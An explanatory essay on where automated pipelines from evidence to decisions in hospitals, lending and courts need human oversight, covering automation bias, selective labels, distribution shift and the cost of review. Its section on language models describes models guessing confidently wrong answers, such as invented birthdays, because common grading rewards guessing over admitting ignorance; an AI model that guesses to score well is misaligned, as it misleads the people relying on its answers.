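# Where automated pipelines from knowledge to decision still need human oversight

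## The steps from knowledge to decision, and where people stand in them

An automated decision pipeline is a sequence of software steps that runs from source material, such as research papers or case files, to a recommendation or a decision about a person. Hospitals use such pipelines to suggest treatments, welfare offices to assess claims, police forces to estimate the risk that a suspect will reoffend, and lenders to approve credit. Some pipelines use machine learning, and others use rules that a programmer wrote by hand. Human oversight is the checking that people do around these pipelines. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, defines it as monitoring tasks that an AI system supports, and intervening in them, to reduce their risks sufficiently.

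A person can step in when an automated system makes a mistake, and European Union law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. But the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that merely adding a person to the process is unlikely to stop a system from harming people. How far this warning applies depends on where in the pipeline the person is and what they are there to do.

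### Seven steps and one drug

The path from knowledge to decision has seven steps: retrieve sources, extract facts from them, appraise their quality, infer, recommend, decide, and act. Real systems merge some of these steps and repeat others. Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that became a standard treatment for severe COVID-19 in 2020, shows how the steps connect. The drug lowered deaths among hospital patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator, but did not help those who needed neither. Every later step depends on the earlier ones preserving that condition.

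A person or a program first has to find the trials. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 47 studies of software that helps produce medical guidelines. One search method in the review found 80% of the relevant papers. Another found only 40%, although 88% of what it returned was relevant. A person reading the search results can throw out an irrelevant paper but is unlikely to notice a missing one.

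Extraction turns each paper into a row of data that records who took part, what dose they received and how many died in each group. Appraisal is the judgement of how far to trust each row, based on questions such as whether patients were assigned to the drug at random and whether the trials agree with one another. Software can handle one of these questions well and another badly. A classifier in the same review scored 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect, at rating the risk that a flawed design had biased the results, and 0.31 at rating inconsistency between studies. Inference combines the remaining rows into an estimate of what the drug does, and for whom.

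This example has two recommendation steps. First, a guideline panel weighs the deaths avoided against the side effects and issues general advice to give dexamethasone to COVID-19 patients who need oxygen. Then a programmer translates the advice into a rule that a hospital's record system can run, and the system applies the rule to one patient and shows an alert. Altammami and colleagues describe a German project that used the dexamethasone recommendation to test a rule format that links each rule to the evidence behind it.

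Translating a guideline into software takes a good deal of interpretation, although it looks clerical. When a French group encoded a hypertension guideline in a structured format and compared the result with a hand-built rule base, only 37% of the logic was identical. In another French study of hypertension, the guideline text explicitly covered only 12.6% of the patient profiles that could in theory occur. Someone has to decide what the software does for the other profiles, and that person may be a programmer who never met the guideline panel.

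Next, a clinician reads the alert and decides whether to prescribe. She may know that the patient's diabetes is badly controlled and that a steroid will raise his blood sugar. If she prescribes, the order goes to the pharmacy and a nurse gives the dose, which is the last step, action. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on keeping prediction, recommendation, decision and execution apart. This matters in the hospital because an administrator could change one setting so that the alert places the order by itself. The medical content of the alert would stay the same, but the system would now act on its recommendation without the clinician deciding.

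Suppose that the extraction software drops the words "who needed oxygen". The pooled estimate, the panel's advice and the alert may then be consistent with each other but wrong for the same patients. The clinician sees a firmly worded message that cites a guideline. She would have to go back to the trial reports to find the mistake, and she has no time to do that. The EDPS notes more generally that what software presents to its user often reflects a series of analytical steps and choices already made. A person who checks and formally approves the decision has therefore not checked the extraction.

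People still connect many of the steps, at least in this field. Altammami and colleagues found no study that combined automated retrieval, extraction, encoding and evaluation into one validated pipeline in a working guideline programme.

### Four functions, each automated to its own degree

Engineers had to divide work between people and machines in cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. In the 1970s, Sheridan and Verplank drew up an early scale with ten levels of automation. At the lowest level the person does everything, and at the highest the computer acts alone and ignores the person. The scale became very influential, but it has only one dimension. On this scale, more automation always means less human control.

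*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each to a different degree. In the drug example, retrieval is acquisition, appraisal and inference are analysis, recommendation and decision are selection, and the order and the dose are action. Extraction falls between acquisition and analysis, because copying a number from a table takes no judgement, but working out which patients the number describes often does.

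It matters which steps are automated, because two systems can be equally "half automated" and fail in different ways. If software finds and summarises all the evidence in a hospital and clinicians make every decision, the weak point is a bad summary that nobody checks. If experts in a second hospital read the trials themselves, but a standing order starts treatment automatically when a patient meets the criteria, the knowledge may be excellent, but the danger is an unusual patient whom nobody looks at before treatment starts. Moving a reviewer from one hospital to the other would not help much, because each lacks a check at a different step.

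Parasuraman and colleagues also observe that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A panel member who once read trials now checks summaries of trials, which calls for different skills and may be harder to do attentively for eight hours. Small differences in the level of automation change the job too. At one level, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At the next, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a set time. The screen may look almost the same in both cases, but if a clinician is called away to an emergency before responding, the computer carries out the order under the veto design and not under the approval design.

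### In the loop, on the loop, over the loop

The usual terms for a person's position refer to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, produces an output and acts.

A person **in the loop** approves each case before anything happens. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, a guide for companies from Singapore's data protection commission, gives the example of a doctor who uses AI to identify possible diagnoses and treatments and makes the final decision herself. Under the framework, the system must give her enough information to decide, such as the factors it used and their weights. The point where the pipeline stops and waits for her is a gate.

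A person **on the loop** watches the system work and intervenes when something looks wrong. If the hospital's software placed dexamethasone orders by itself and a pharmacist monitored the orders and could cancel any of them, the pharmacist would be on the loop. Someone in this position needs time to intervene as well as the authority to do so. The EDPS says similarly that the driver of a self-driving car can rescue an unforeseen situation only with enough time to react and an interface that helps.

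A person **over the loop** sets the rules and audits the results. A hospital's medicines committee, for example, might decide which patients should trigger the alert, read a sample of cases each month and rewrite the rule if it misfires. PDPC uses "over the loop" and "on the loop" as two names for the watching role, but this section separates them because the pharmacist who watches can save today's patient, while the committee's changes can only protect later ones. The committee may, however, see a pattern across five hundred cases that no one could see in a single case.

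The same system can have people in different positions at different steps. PDPC describes Suade Labs, a company whose software produces regulatory reports for financial institutions. Suade keeps a person in the loop for interpreting results, because a mistake could put a client in breach of the rules, but uses lighter supervision for tuning the model. A pipeline can also use routing, which sends a reviewer only some cases, chosen by the system's confidence, the stakes or the type of case. EDPS (2026), in a checklist on human intervention, calls for formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter arrangements where it is low. Routing by confidence assumes that the software can recognise the cases it cannot handle, which the EDPS's earlier paper lists among the assumptions that often prove false.

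### What a reviewer catches, and what a reviewer spoils

A reviewer in any of these positions can fail by agreeing too easily. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs, can affect even diligent and knowledgeable people. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The radiologists' accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience. When operators accept outputs mainly because a machine produced them, the decision is effectively automated even though a person approves it. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this.

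Two numbers describe how well a reviewer does. The catch rate is the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer corrects. The false reversal rate is the share of the machine's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. In an invented example, the dexamethasone software assesses 1,000 patients and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of the 50, a catch rate of 60%, and wrongly changes 19 of the 950 correct outputs, a false reversal rate of 2%. After review, 20 of the machine's errors remain and the reviewer has added 19 of her own, so 39 patients get the wrong advice instead of 50. With a false reversal rate of 4%, she would add 38 errors, for a total of 58, so more patients would get the wrong advice than without her review, even though she would still catch 60% of the machine's errors.

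An override is any departure from the machine's recommendation, right or wrong. In the first version of the example, the hospital's records would show 49 overrides, but not that 30 helped and 19 did harm. To find that out, somebody has to establish the right answer independently. The count of 50 errors must also include any patient who needed the drug but triggered no alert, and a reviewer who sees only alerts cannot catch those errors.

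*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats this kind of monitoring as signal detection, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a faint signal from noise. The reviewer looks for cues that something is wrong, and the cues have to be available, visible and early enough to use. The theory explains why reviewers who catch more errors also tend to spoil more correct results. A reviewer who simply becomes more suspicious changes more outputs, both wrong and right. To catch more errors without spoiling more correct results, she needs better cues, such as the patient's oxygen reading beside the alert, or more skill in reading them. The paper separates monitoring from intervention because a reviewer may spot an error but lack the authority or the means to stop it.

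### Three reasons for calling oversight necessary

People can mean quite different things when they say that a pipeline needs human oversight. If a hospital requires a clinician to sign every dexamethasone order, for example, what evidence would justify dropping the signature?

If the reason for requiring a clinician's signature is **accuracy**, the test is to compare error rates with and without the clinician. The EDPS relies on this reason when it defines effective oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. But the clinician may not improve accuracy. Crootof and colleagues, whom the EDPS quotes, warn that a badly designed pairing can combine human slowness and bias with the software's inflexibility. A hospital that wants the signature only for accuracy should redesign or abolish the check if signing clinicians catch almost no errors.

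That finding would not settle the matter if the reason for human oversight is **accountability**, the demand that someone answer for the outcome. A patient who suffers harm is owed an explanation from a person who could have acted otherwise, and a low error rate does not supply one. In a talk summarised by Langer and colleagues, Langer and Sterz argue that an effective overseer needs enough control over the system, access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role. They equate this with being morally responsible and having fitting intentions. A clinician with ten seconds per order and no view of the evidence does not meet these conditions, so the hospital has someone to blame rather than someone who can answer for the outcome. Verfassungsblog (2025) questions whether a human's mere presence implies accountability or is largely symbolic. The EDPS gives the example of the exams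 regulator Ofqual, which used an algorithm to standardise British school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Evidence about accountability therefore concerns overseers' powers, information and time more than error rates.

The remaining reason for requiring a signature is that **nobody has yet tested the system for this use**. The hospital can validate the software, which means measuring its errors against a trusted reference standard before relying on it. It can also run the software on live patients with the alerts hidden and compare its output with what clinicians did. If the results are good enough, this reason for the signature no longer applies. But a test in one hospital is weak evidence about another where nurses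 record oxygen in a different field, and a difference of that sort between the tested cases and the new ones (a distribution shift) reopens the question. Most guideline software is at an early stage of testing. None of the studies that Altammami and colleagues reviewed had evaluated an automated component inside an operating guideline programme. Until someone does, a human check is a reasonable precaution, but how much it protects patients depends on the share of errors the reviewer catches, and a hospital that has not tested its software has usually not measured that either.

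## What a pipeline cannot infer from its own data

Careful programming cannot prevent some errors, because the data that a pipeline works from do not contain the answer. No software can read from a patient's file what would have happened under a treatment the patient never had. A reviewer can help only if she knows something that is missing from the pipeline. If nobody knows the answer, somebody has to collect new data or run a test, because approving the output does not supply the missing information. Six such limits recur in medicine, lending and the courts.

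### A prediction is not the effect of an action

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that said patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that fewer of them died.

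The rule correctly described how asthmatics fared under the care they received, but the hospitals needed to know how they would fare at home. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, explains that asthmatics are at lower risk only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively. A hospital that used the rule to decide admissions would have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that lowered their risk.

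Suppose 1,000 asthmatics all went to intensive care and 50 died, but 200 would have died at home. The data show a death rate of 5% in intensive care. Data on ten times as many patients would make that estimate more precise but would not help estimate the 20% death rate at home. Statisticians call a quantity identified if, under stated assumptions, an unlimited supply of the same kind of data would determine its value. The death rate at home is not identified here because every patient in the data went to intensive care.

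Identifying a treatment's effect from ordinary records usually takes two assumptions. The records must include every factor that influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If they leave one out, the comparison suffers from confounding. For example, intensive care can look harmful because sicker patients are more likely both to go there and to die. Each kind of patient must also get each treatment some of the time, or there is nobody to compare. The pneumonia data had 46 features, from age to chest X-ray findings, and none recorded the treatment. Even if one had, the data would have included few asthmatics who were sent home, and those few were probably the mildest cases. The dexamethasone trials avoided both problems because they assigned patients to the drug at random.

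Ordinary testing would not have exposed the asthma rule. The asthma patients in the test set had also received intensive care, so the rule made the predictions more accurate. On one of the project's datasets, neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a simpler method, scored 0.77. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. The team still rejected the neural networks because, although it knew how to repair the asthma problem, it could not see what else the networks had learned. For example, they might have rated pregnant women as low-risk for the same reason.

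Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 9,847 patients from one of the project's datasets and tested it on the other 4,352. It shows each feature's contribution as a graph that an expert can delete or redraw. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. The researchers suspect the same cause but say someone would have to investigate.

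If the model is readable, a clinician who knows how hospitals treat asthmatics can therefore see that the rule points in the wrong direction, but not how large the corrected effect should be. Estimating that would require data from asthmatics who received less care, which Caruana (2017) notes in a keynote talk would be unethical to collect, so the size of the correction rests on expert opinion. Whether the model needs correcting depends on its use. Caruana (2022) considers the original model correct for a health insurer, which only wants to forecast deaths under existing care.

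### Outcomes that past decisions hid

A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it lends the money, and a court learns whether a defendant comes back for trial only if a judge releases him. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes how this makes it hard to compare software with human decision-makers. Earlier human choices determined which cases have recorded outcomes, so those cases are not a random sample.

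A hypothetical bank has 1,000 applicants. Its loan officers approve people with irregular incomes only after seeing something reassuring that is not in the application file, such as healthy savings.

| Applicants | Approved | Defaults among the approved | Declined | Defaults if the bank had lent to the declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 with a salary | 500 | 50 | 200 | 40 |
| 300 with an irregular income | 100 | 5 | 200 | 60 |

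A model trained on the approved loans estimates the risk of default at 10% for salaried applicants and 5% for those with irregular incomes. If the bank tests the model on approved loans it set aside, the results match both figures. The bank then lends to all 300 applicants with irregular incomes, and 65 of them, about 22%, default. Among all 700 salaried applicants, the figure would have been about 13%, so the model ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

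The bank cannot see the last column. As far as its records show, anywhere from none to all of the 200 declined applicants with irregular incomes would have defaulted, so the true rate for the whole group lies between 2% and 68%. Bounding a rate this way is called partial identification, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reports results of this kind for cases where a judge may see facts that the records omit. To get a single number, the paper needs to assume that selection is unrelated to the outcome among people with identical records, and that every kind of person has some chance of selection. The officers who looked at savings violated the first assumption. The second fails when all officers refuse the same kind of applicant, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that standard corrections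 often do not work even if the records omit nothing.

Real lenders have this problem too. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented how accurate and fair a credit model was for all applicants. Retraining on newly approved loans may not help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) works through a case in which only one kind of person is accepted and all of them have the same outcome. Fitting the model to those outcomes pushes it to the most extreme setting allowed, and there are no outcomes from refused applicants to serve as counterexamples.

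Medicine has known this problem for decades as verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. If only some patients get the definitive test, estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy can be wrong for the rest. In severe neurological illness, a decision to stop treatment can mean nobody finds out whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) replaces these missing outcomes with experts' guesses about what would have happened, and calls the guesses imperfect. They may be the best evidence available, but the experts learned from patients whose treatment continued, so the outcomes missing from the data are also missing from their experience.

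A loan officer who reviews the model's refusals has never seen what refused applicants do with a loan either. The bank can get this information directly by lending to a small random share of the people it would normally refuse and accepting the losses.

Courts cannot easily release people at random, but they often assign cases to judges nearly at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this in a test they call contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70 of 100 similar ones. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and have the software pick the 20 riskiest for detention. They then compare the remaining 70 with the strict judge's 70. Everyone in both groups was released, so the researchers don't have to guess what a jailed person would have done. If fewer of the software's 70 fail to appear, the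 software has done better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, also used the near-random assignment of cases. In their simulation, an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by 42.0% without more crime. So evaluation is possible despite selective labels. But the result is still a simulation of what would happen if courts followed the algorithm, and comparisons between judges need their own assumptions. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) gives a hypothetical example about liability for negligence. The judge who finds the most people liable does so for 95% of the negligent and 5% of the careful, while the judge who finds the fewest liable does so for 55% of the negligent and 45% of the careful. A researcher who attributed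 the difference to strictness alone would draw the wrong conclusions, because the first judge is much better at telling negligent people from careful ones. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes improved methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues that replace some of the rules of thumb in current use.

### Facts that nobody recorded

The loan officers' knowledge of savings also shows how much can depend on a fact missing from the file. Missing facts cause errors even when every outcome is known.

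A column can look full even when readings are missing. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero, because zero stood for a reading that was missing or assumed normal. Caruana and colleagues found no recorded rates between 40 and 120, the range that includes almost every healthy adult. A blood test for kidney function was coded the same way, and the model predicted a lower risk for patients without a result, presumably because doctors do not order the test for people who look well. The zero therefore partly reflected the doctor's impression of the patient. If a hospital began testing everyone, the data would lose that information even though the columns stayed the same.

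Other facts never enter a database. A judge may know that a teenager belongs to a gang even if the file does not mention it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who asks a language model about "phones", meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Software in Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme filled such a gap by averaging annual income over fortnights. More training does not help if the input lacks the fact. If a doctor diagnoses a heart attack from a blood test, software that receives only the electrical tracing of the heart can recover the diagnosis only as far as the tracing reflects it.

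Reviewers can do more about facts missing from the data than about a pipeline's other limits, because they can get information from elsewhere. A nurse can see that the patient is confused, and a caseworker can phone the claimant and ask. If the caseworker only reads the same file as the software, she lacks the same facts, and her agreement adds little.

Extra information can also make decisions worse. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges treat noise as signal, so a judge who sees the defendant in person may become more confident without becoming more accurate. An organisation can check whether extra information helps by comparing the outcomes of decisions made with and without it, although selective labels complicate the comparison. It can also ask reviewers to record the fact behind each override. If the same fact keeps coming up, the organisation should add a field for it to the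 pipeline's data.

### New cases and misplaced confidence

Most prediction software attaches a confidence score to its output. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the software is right, so that, for example, it is right in about 90% of the cases it scores at 90%. A model that is calibrated on one set of cases can lose its calibration when the cases change.

Software that reads scans might report 90% confidence and be right for 900 of 1,000 patients at the hospital that tested it. A second hospital might take half of its scans on a different machine, and the software might be right on only 60% of those. It would then give a wrong reading to 250 of every 1,000 patients there, instead of the expected 100. If it still reported 90% confidence for every scan, and the hospital sent reviewers only the scans with scores below 85%, the reviewers would see none of the 250 errors.

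Images from the new machine may look different from the training images, and a program that compares the two sets can detect the shift. Such a program cannot help when the inputs look the same but now predict a different outcome. After vaccination, a COVID-19 patient of a given age and oxygen level had a better chance of survival than a similar patient in early 2020. A model from 2020 would have given both patients similar scores, and only by checking later outcomes could anyone have found that the vaccinated patient's score was too pessimistic.

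Training can also make a language model's confidence less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts showing that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had well-calibrated confidence on multiple-choice questions after its initial training on text, but less so after reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for preferred answers. A pipeline may also prompt a language model to state how confident it is. *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) describes an open-source pipeline that uses Anthropic's Claude models to carry out systematic reviews of medical studies. The pipeline produces confidence scores for the data it extracts, but Lin and Yeh state that the scores are uncalibrated and serve only to sort the work.

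A reviewer may notice a shift if the errors are glaring, but a rise in the error rate from 10% to 25% is hard to spot one case at a time. The dependable remedy is to take a random sample of recent local cases, including those with high scores, establish the right answers independently, and compare them with the pipeline's. This still takes people, but they act as testers, and their result applies to every case.

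### Language models that must answer

Pipelines increasingly use language models to extract facts and draft conclusions, but these models sometimes hallucinate, or produce plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They attribute hallucinations to how models learn from text and how developers grade them.

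The argument about learning compares writing true statements with recognising them. Let V be the set of plausible true statements and E the much larger set of plausible false ones. A language model gives every statement a probability, so it can double as a classifier: call a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. Test this classifier on an even mix of true statements from the training text and random false ones, and call its error rate err_iiv, for "is it valid". Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of false statements in the model's own output, err, obeys

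err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration.

Suppose the classifier accepts 10% of the false statements and rejects true statements that account for 10% of the training text. Each accepted false statement has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than 10% of the model's output. If the model is calibrated, about another 10% of its output consists of statements below the threshold, as in the training text. True statements can make up only a small share of the output below the threshold, at most |V|/|E| of the total output, so the rest of that 10% is false. The model's error rate is therefore at least about 20%, compared with 10% for the classifier.

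The size of err_iiv depends on the subject. Models rarely get spelling wrong because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can know only the ones it has read. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample estimates how often the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. The exact theorem subtracts terms from this minimum that shrink as the data grow. With 364 wrong dates for each person and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum is about 8% for a million training examples and 18% for a hundred million.

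The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, which would probably lead to more hallucinations. The proof also assumes calibration, which ordinary training on text tends to produce, and this limits its conclusion. Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models that have had only this initial training. A program that has a list of known answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates, but it no longer imitates the distribution of the text.

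Finished language models still guess, and Kalai and colleagues blame the grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined work this way. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure would then expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it does better to abstain. Searching documents before answering reduces hallucinations, but under the current grading, guessing still raises the expected score when the search fails.

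Some experiments suggest that it is easy to make a model abstain. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, 100 questions without the evidence needed to answer them. The model declined none by default and all 100 when instructed to decline in such cases. But a program that refused every question would also have scored 100%, so the result shows that the model follows instructions but is little evidence of whether it can tell what it knows. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) is more informative, because its tests also count the loss of correct answers. Moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

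Each step in a pipeline should be allowed to leave a blank. If a trial report does not state the dose, software that must fill the cell will put in a plausible number, and a reviewer can find the mistake only by opening the report. If the cell is marked "not reported", she can see what is missing. She can correct individual errors by checking claims against their sources, but she needs a test to measure how often the model answers when it should have abstained. What she should then do with the blanks depends on when a human check is worth the effort.

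### Weighing benefit against harm

Choosing the threshold t is partly a value judgement, though it looks technical. A threshold of 90% means counting a wrong answer as nine times as bad as a right answer is good. Kalai and colleagues would ideally match the penalty to the real-world harm of mistakes, but they consider this impractical for general tests because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Someone therefore has to choose the threshold.

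Guideline panels openly make value judgments that trial data cannot settle. Suppose a drug prevents three strokes and causes four serious bleeds for every 1,000 patients. If a stroke is twice as bad as a bleed, the drug does more good than harm, by six units to four. If the two are equally bad, it does more harm than good, by four to three. A larger trial would make both rates more certain, but it would not measure how bad a stroke is relative to a bleed.

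Many guideline panels use GRADE to rate evidence and turn it into recommendations. Under its evidence-to-decision frameworks, a panel judges the size of the benefits and harms and the certainty of the evidence, then separately considers how much people value each outcome, what the treatment costs, and whether it is fair, acceptable and feasible. Research can inform all of these judgments. For example, a survey can establish how patients feel about strokes and bleeds, but not whose view should prevail if patients disagree with each other or with the people who pay.

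Lin and Yeh's pipeline has five compulsory gates where people must decide, including the GRADE rating of the evidence and the interpretation of the results for clinical practice. They cite a review of 37 studies in which language models had covered ten of the thirteen steps of a systematic review, all except writing the protocol, rating certainty and interpretation. Software might well learn to rate certainty as consistently as experts do, but a better model would not make weighing strokes against bleeds a factual question.

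In the courts, the value judgement is easy to overlook because the software predicts something that sounds factual. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a judge may care about racial inequity, or about violent crime in particular, while the algorithm predicts overall crime risk. *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) criticises the common assumption that a model trained on factual labels is suited to normative judgements. Whether a defendant will reoffend is a factual question, but records of reoffending cannot determine how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail who has not been convicted.

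Only people can overcome this limit, but the reviewer of individual cases is often the wrong person to do it. If each clinician decided for herself how many bleeds were worth accepting to prevent one stroke, similar patients would get different treatment depending on who was on duty. A panel, a legislature or the patient has a better claim to decide. A test can then show the consequences of each choice, such as how many more people a court would jail if it lowered its threshold.

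### Ten steps at 95%

These limits affect different steps, and a case can go wrong at any of them. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, a case has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of getting through all ten without an error. Lin and Yeh calculate this for their own ten-stage pipeline, but add that the calculation substantially overstates the problem. They have not yet reported validation data for the pipeline.

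The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that every error matters and that nobody corrects any. Some errors do no harm, as when a search misses a small trial that agrees with all the others. Conventional statistical software does the arithmetic without introducing any language-model errors. People also correct errors along the way. If a reviewer corrected 60% of the faulty cases after the fifth step without spoiling any good ones, the overall figure would rise from 60% to about 70%. Errors also tend to cluster. If the same badly written 5% of reports caused the errors at every step, the other 95% would come through intact.

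The assumption can also be too optimistic. If each step fails on a different 5% of cases, only 50% of cases are processed without an error. The 95% may also be too high, because developers often test a step on clean inputs, while in the working pipeline it receives the previous step's output, which may contain errors. A single extraction error in a guideline pipeline also affects every patient to whom the resulting rule applies. The pipeline may therefore give good advice for years and then produce one bad rule for thousands of people, though an average of 60% suggests that errors occur at a steady rate.

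Assuming that checks are independent is most misleading when it makes a check look stronger than it is. Two checkers that each miss 5% of errors will both miss only 0.25% of them if their misses are independent, but 5% if they miss the same errors. Lin and Yeh's pipeline screens each study twice with the same model, and they describe agreement between the two passes as a measure of the model's stability, not as a second opinion. A human reviewer can be closer to an independent check, but if she works from the model's summary, she is likely to miss whatever it left out.

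| Limit | Remedy by a person | Remedy by testing or new data |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction is not the effect of an action | An expert who knows how patients were treated can spot a rule that points the wrong way, if the model is readable | A randomised trial, or records that include treatment and enough comparable patients; sometimes unethical |
| Selective labels | Little, because the reviewer has not seen the missing outcomes either | Approve a random few of the cases normally refused, or compare decision-makers who receive similar cases |
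| Unrecorded facts | Strong, if the reviewer can see the patient, question the claimant or consult another source | Record the missing fact, then test whether it improves decisions |
| Distribution shift | Weak, because single cases rarely reveal a change in the error rate | Check a random sample of recent local cases, including those with high confidence |
| Language models that must answer | Check claims against their sources and deal with the blanks | Measure wrong answers and abstentions together, and set the threshold from the results |
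| Value judgements | A panel, a legislature or the patient decides how to weigh the outcomes | None for the judgement itself; tests can show the consequences of each choice |

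## When a human check is worth its cost

Even a reviewer who removes more errors than she adds takes time that the organisation could spend elsewhere. Whether her check is worthwhile depends on how often the machine is wrong, how well she reviews, how serious each kind of mistake is and which cases she sees.

### The value of one review

Let e be the chance that the machine is wrong about a case, s the reviewer's catch rate and f her false reversal rate. Let L be the cost of an error that nobody corrects, K the cost of wrongly changing a correct output, and c the cost of the review. The machine is wrong with probability e, and the reviewer then saves L with probability s. It is right with probability 1 − e, and she then causes a loss of K with probability f. She costs c either way. The expected net value of reviewing the case is therefore

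e·s·L − (1 − e)·f·K − c

Suppose the dexamethasone software assesses 10,000 patients and gets 200 of them (2%) wrong. A reviewer checks every case, correcting 40% of the errors but wrongly reversing 1% of the correct outputs. She fixes 80 errors and introduces 98 new ones, so 218 patients get the wrong advice instead of 200. Even a 1% false reversal rate adds more errors than she removes, because correct outputs outnumber errors 49 to 1.

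If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad and her time is free, review breaks even at an error rate of e = f/(s + f), or about 2.4%. Below that rate, checking everything does more harm than good. If an uncorrected error is five times as bad as a wrong reversal, the break-even rate falls to about 0.5%, and the hospital should review all 10,000 cases. If each mistake costs £1,000 and each review costs £5, it rises to about 3.7%. Choosing L and K takes the same kind of value judgement as weighing strokes against bleeds.

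The same reviewer is much more useful if she sees the cases most likely to contain errors. Suppose 1,000 of the patients have patchy oxygen records, and these patients account for 150 of the 200 errors.

| Policy | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Review all 10,000 cases | 80 | 98 | 218 |
| Review only the 1,000 patchy records | 60 | about 9 | about 149 |

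The other 9,000 cases contain 50 errors, a rate of about 0.6%. Reviewing them too would correct 20 errors and add about 90. The table assumes that the reviewer does equally well on both groups, but cases that are hard for software can also be hard for people. If she caught only 5% of the errors in the patchy records, she would correct about eight and add about nine, and the benefit of routing would disappear.

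### Choosing the cases

Engineers studied this choice long before hospitals used machine learning. Chow (1957) considered a machine that reads printed characters and can reject one instead of guessing, and he gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. The resulting principle, Chow's rule, is to reject a case when the expected loss from the machine's answer is at least the loss from rejecting it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers, where a rejection counts as 0.2 of an error. The machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, no if it is below 20%, and rejects everything in between.

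If the reviewer is perfect (s = 1 and f = 0), the review formula reduces to Chow's rule, under which a review is worth its cost when e is greater than c/L. For a fallible reviewer, the threshold is (fK + c)/(sL + fK), which is 2.4% in the example. The hospital should then review any case in which the software's confidence is below about 97.6%, provided that the software is right about 97.6% of the time when it reports that level of confidence.

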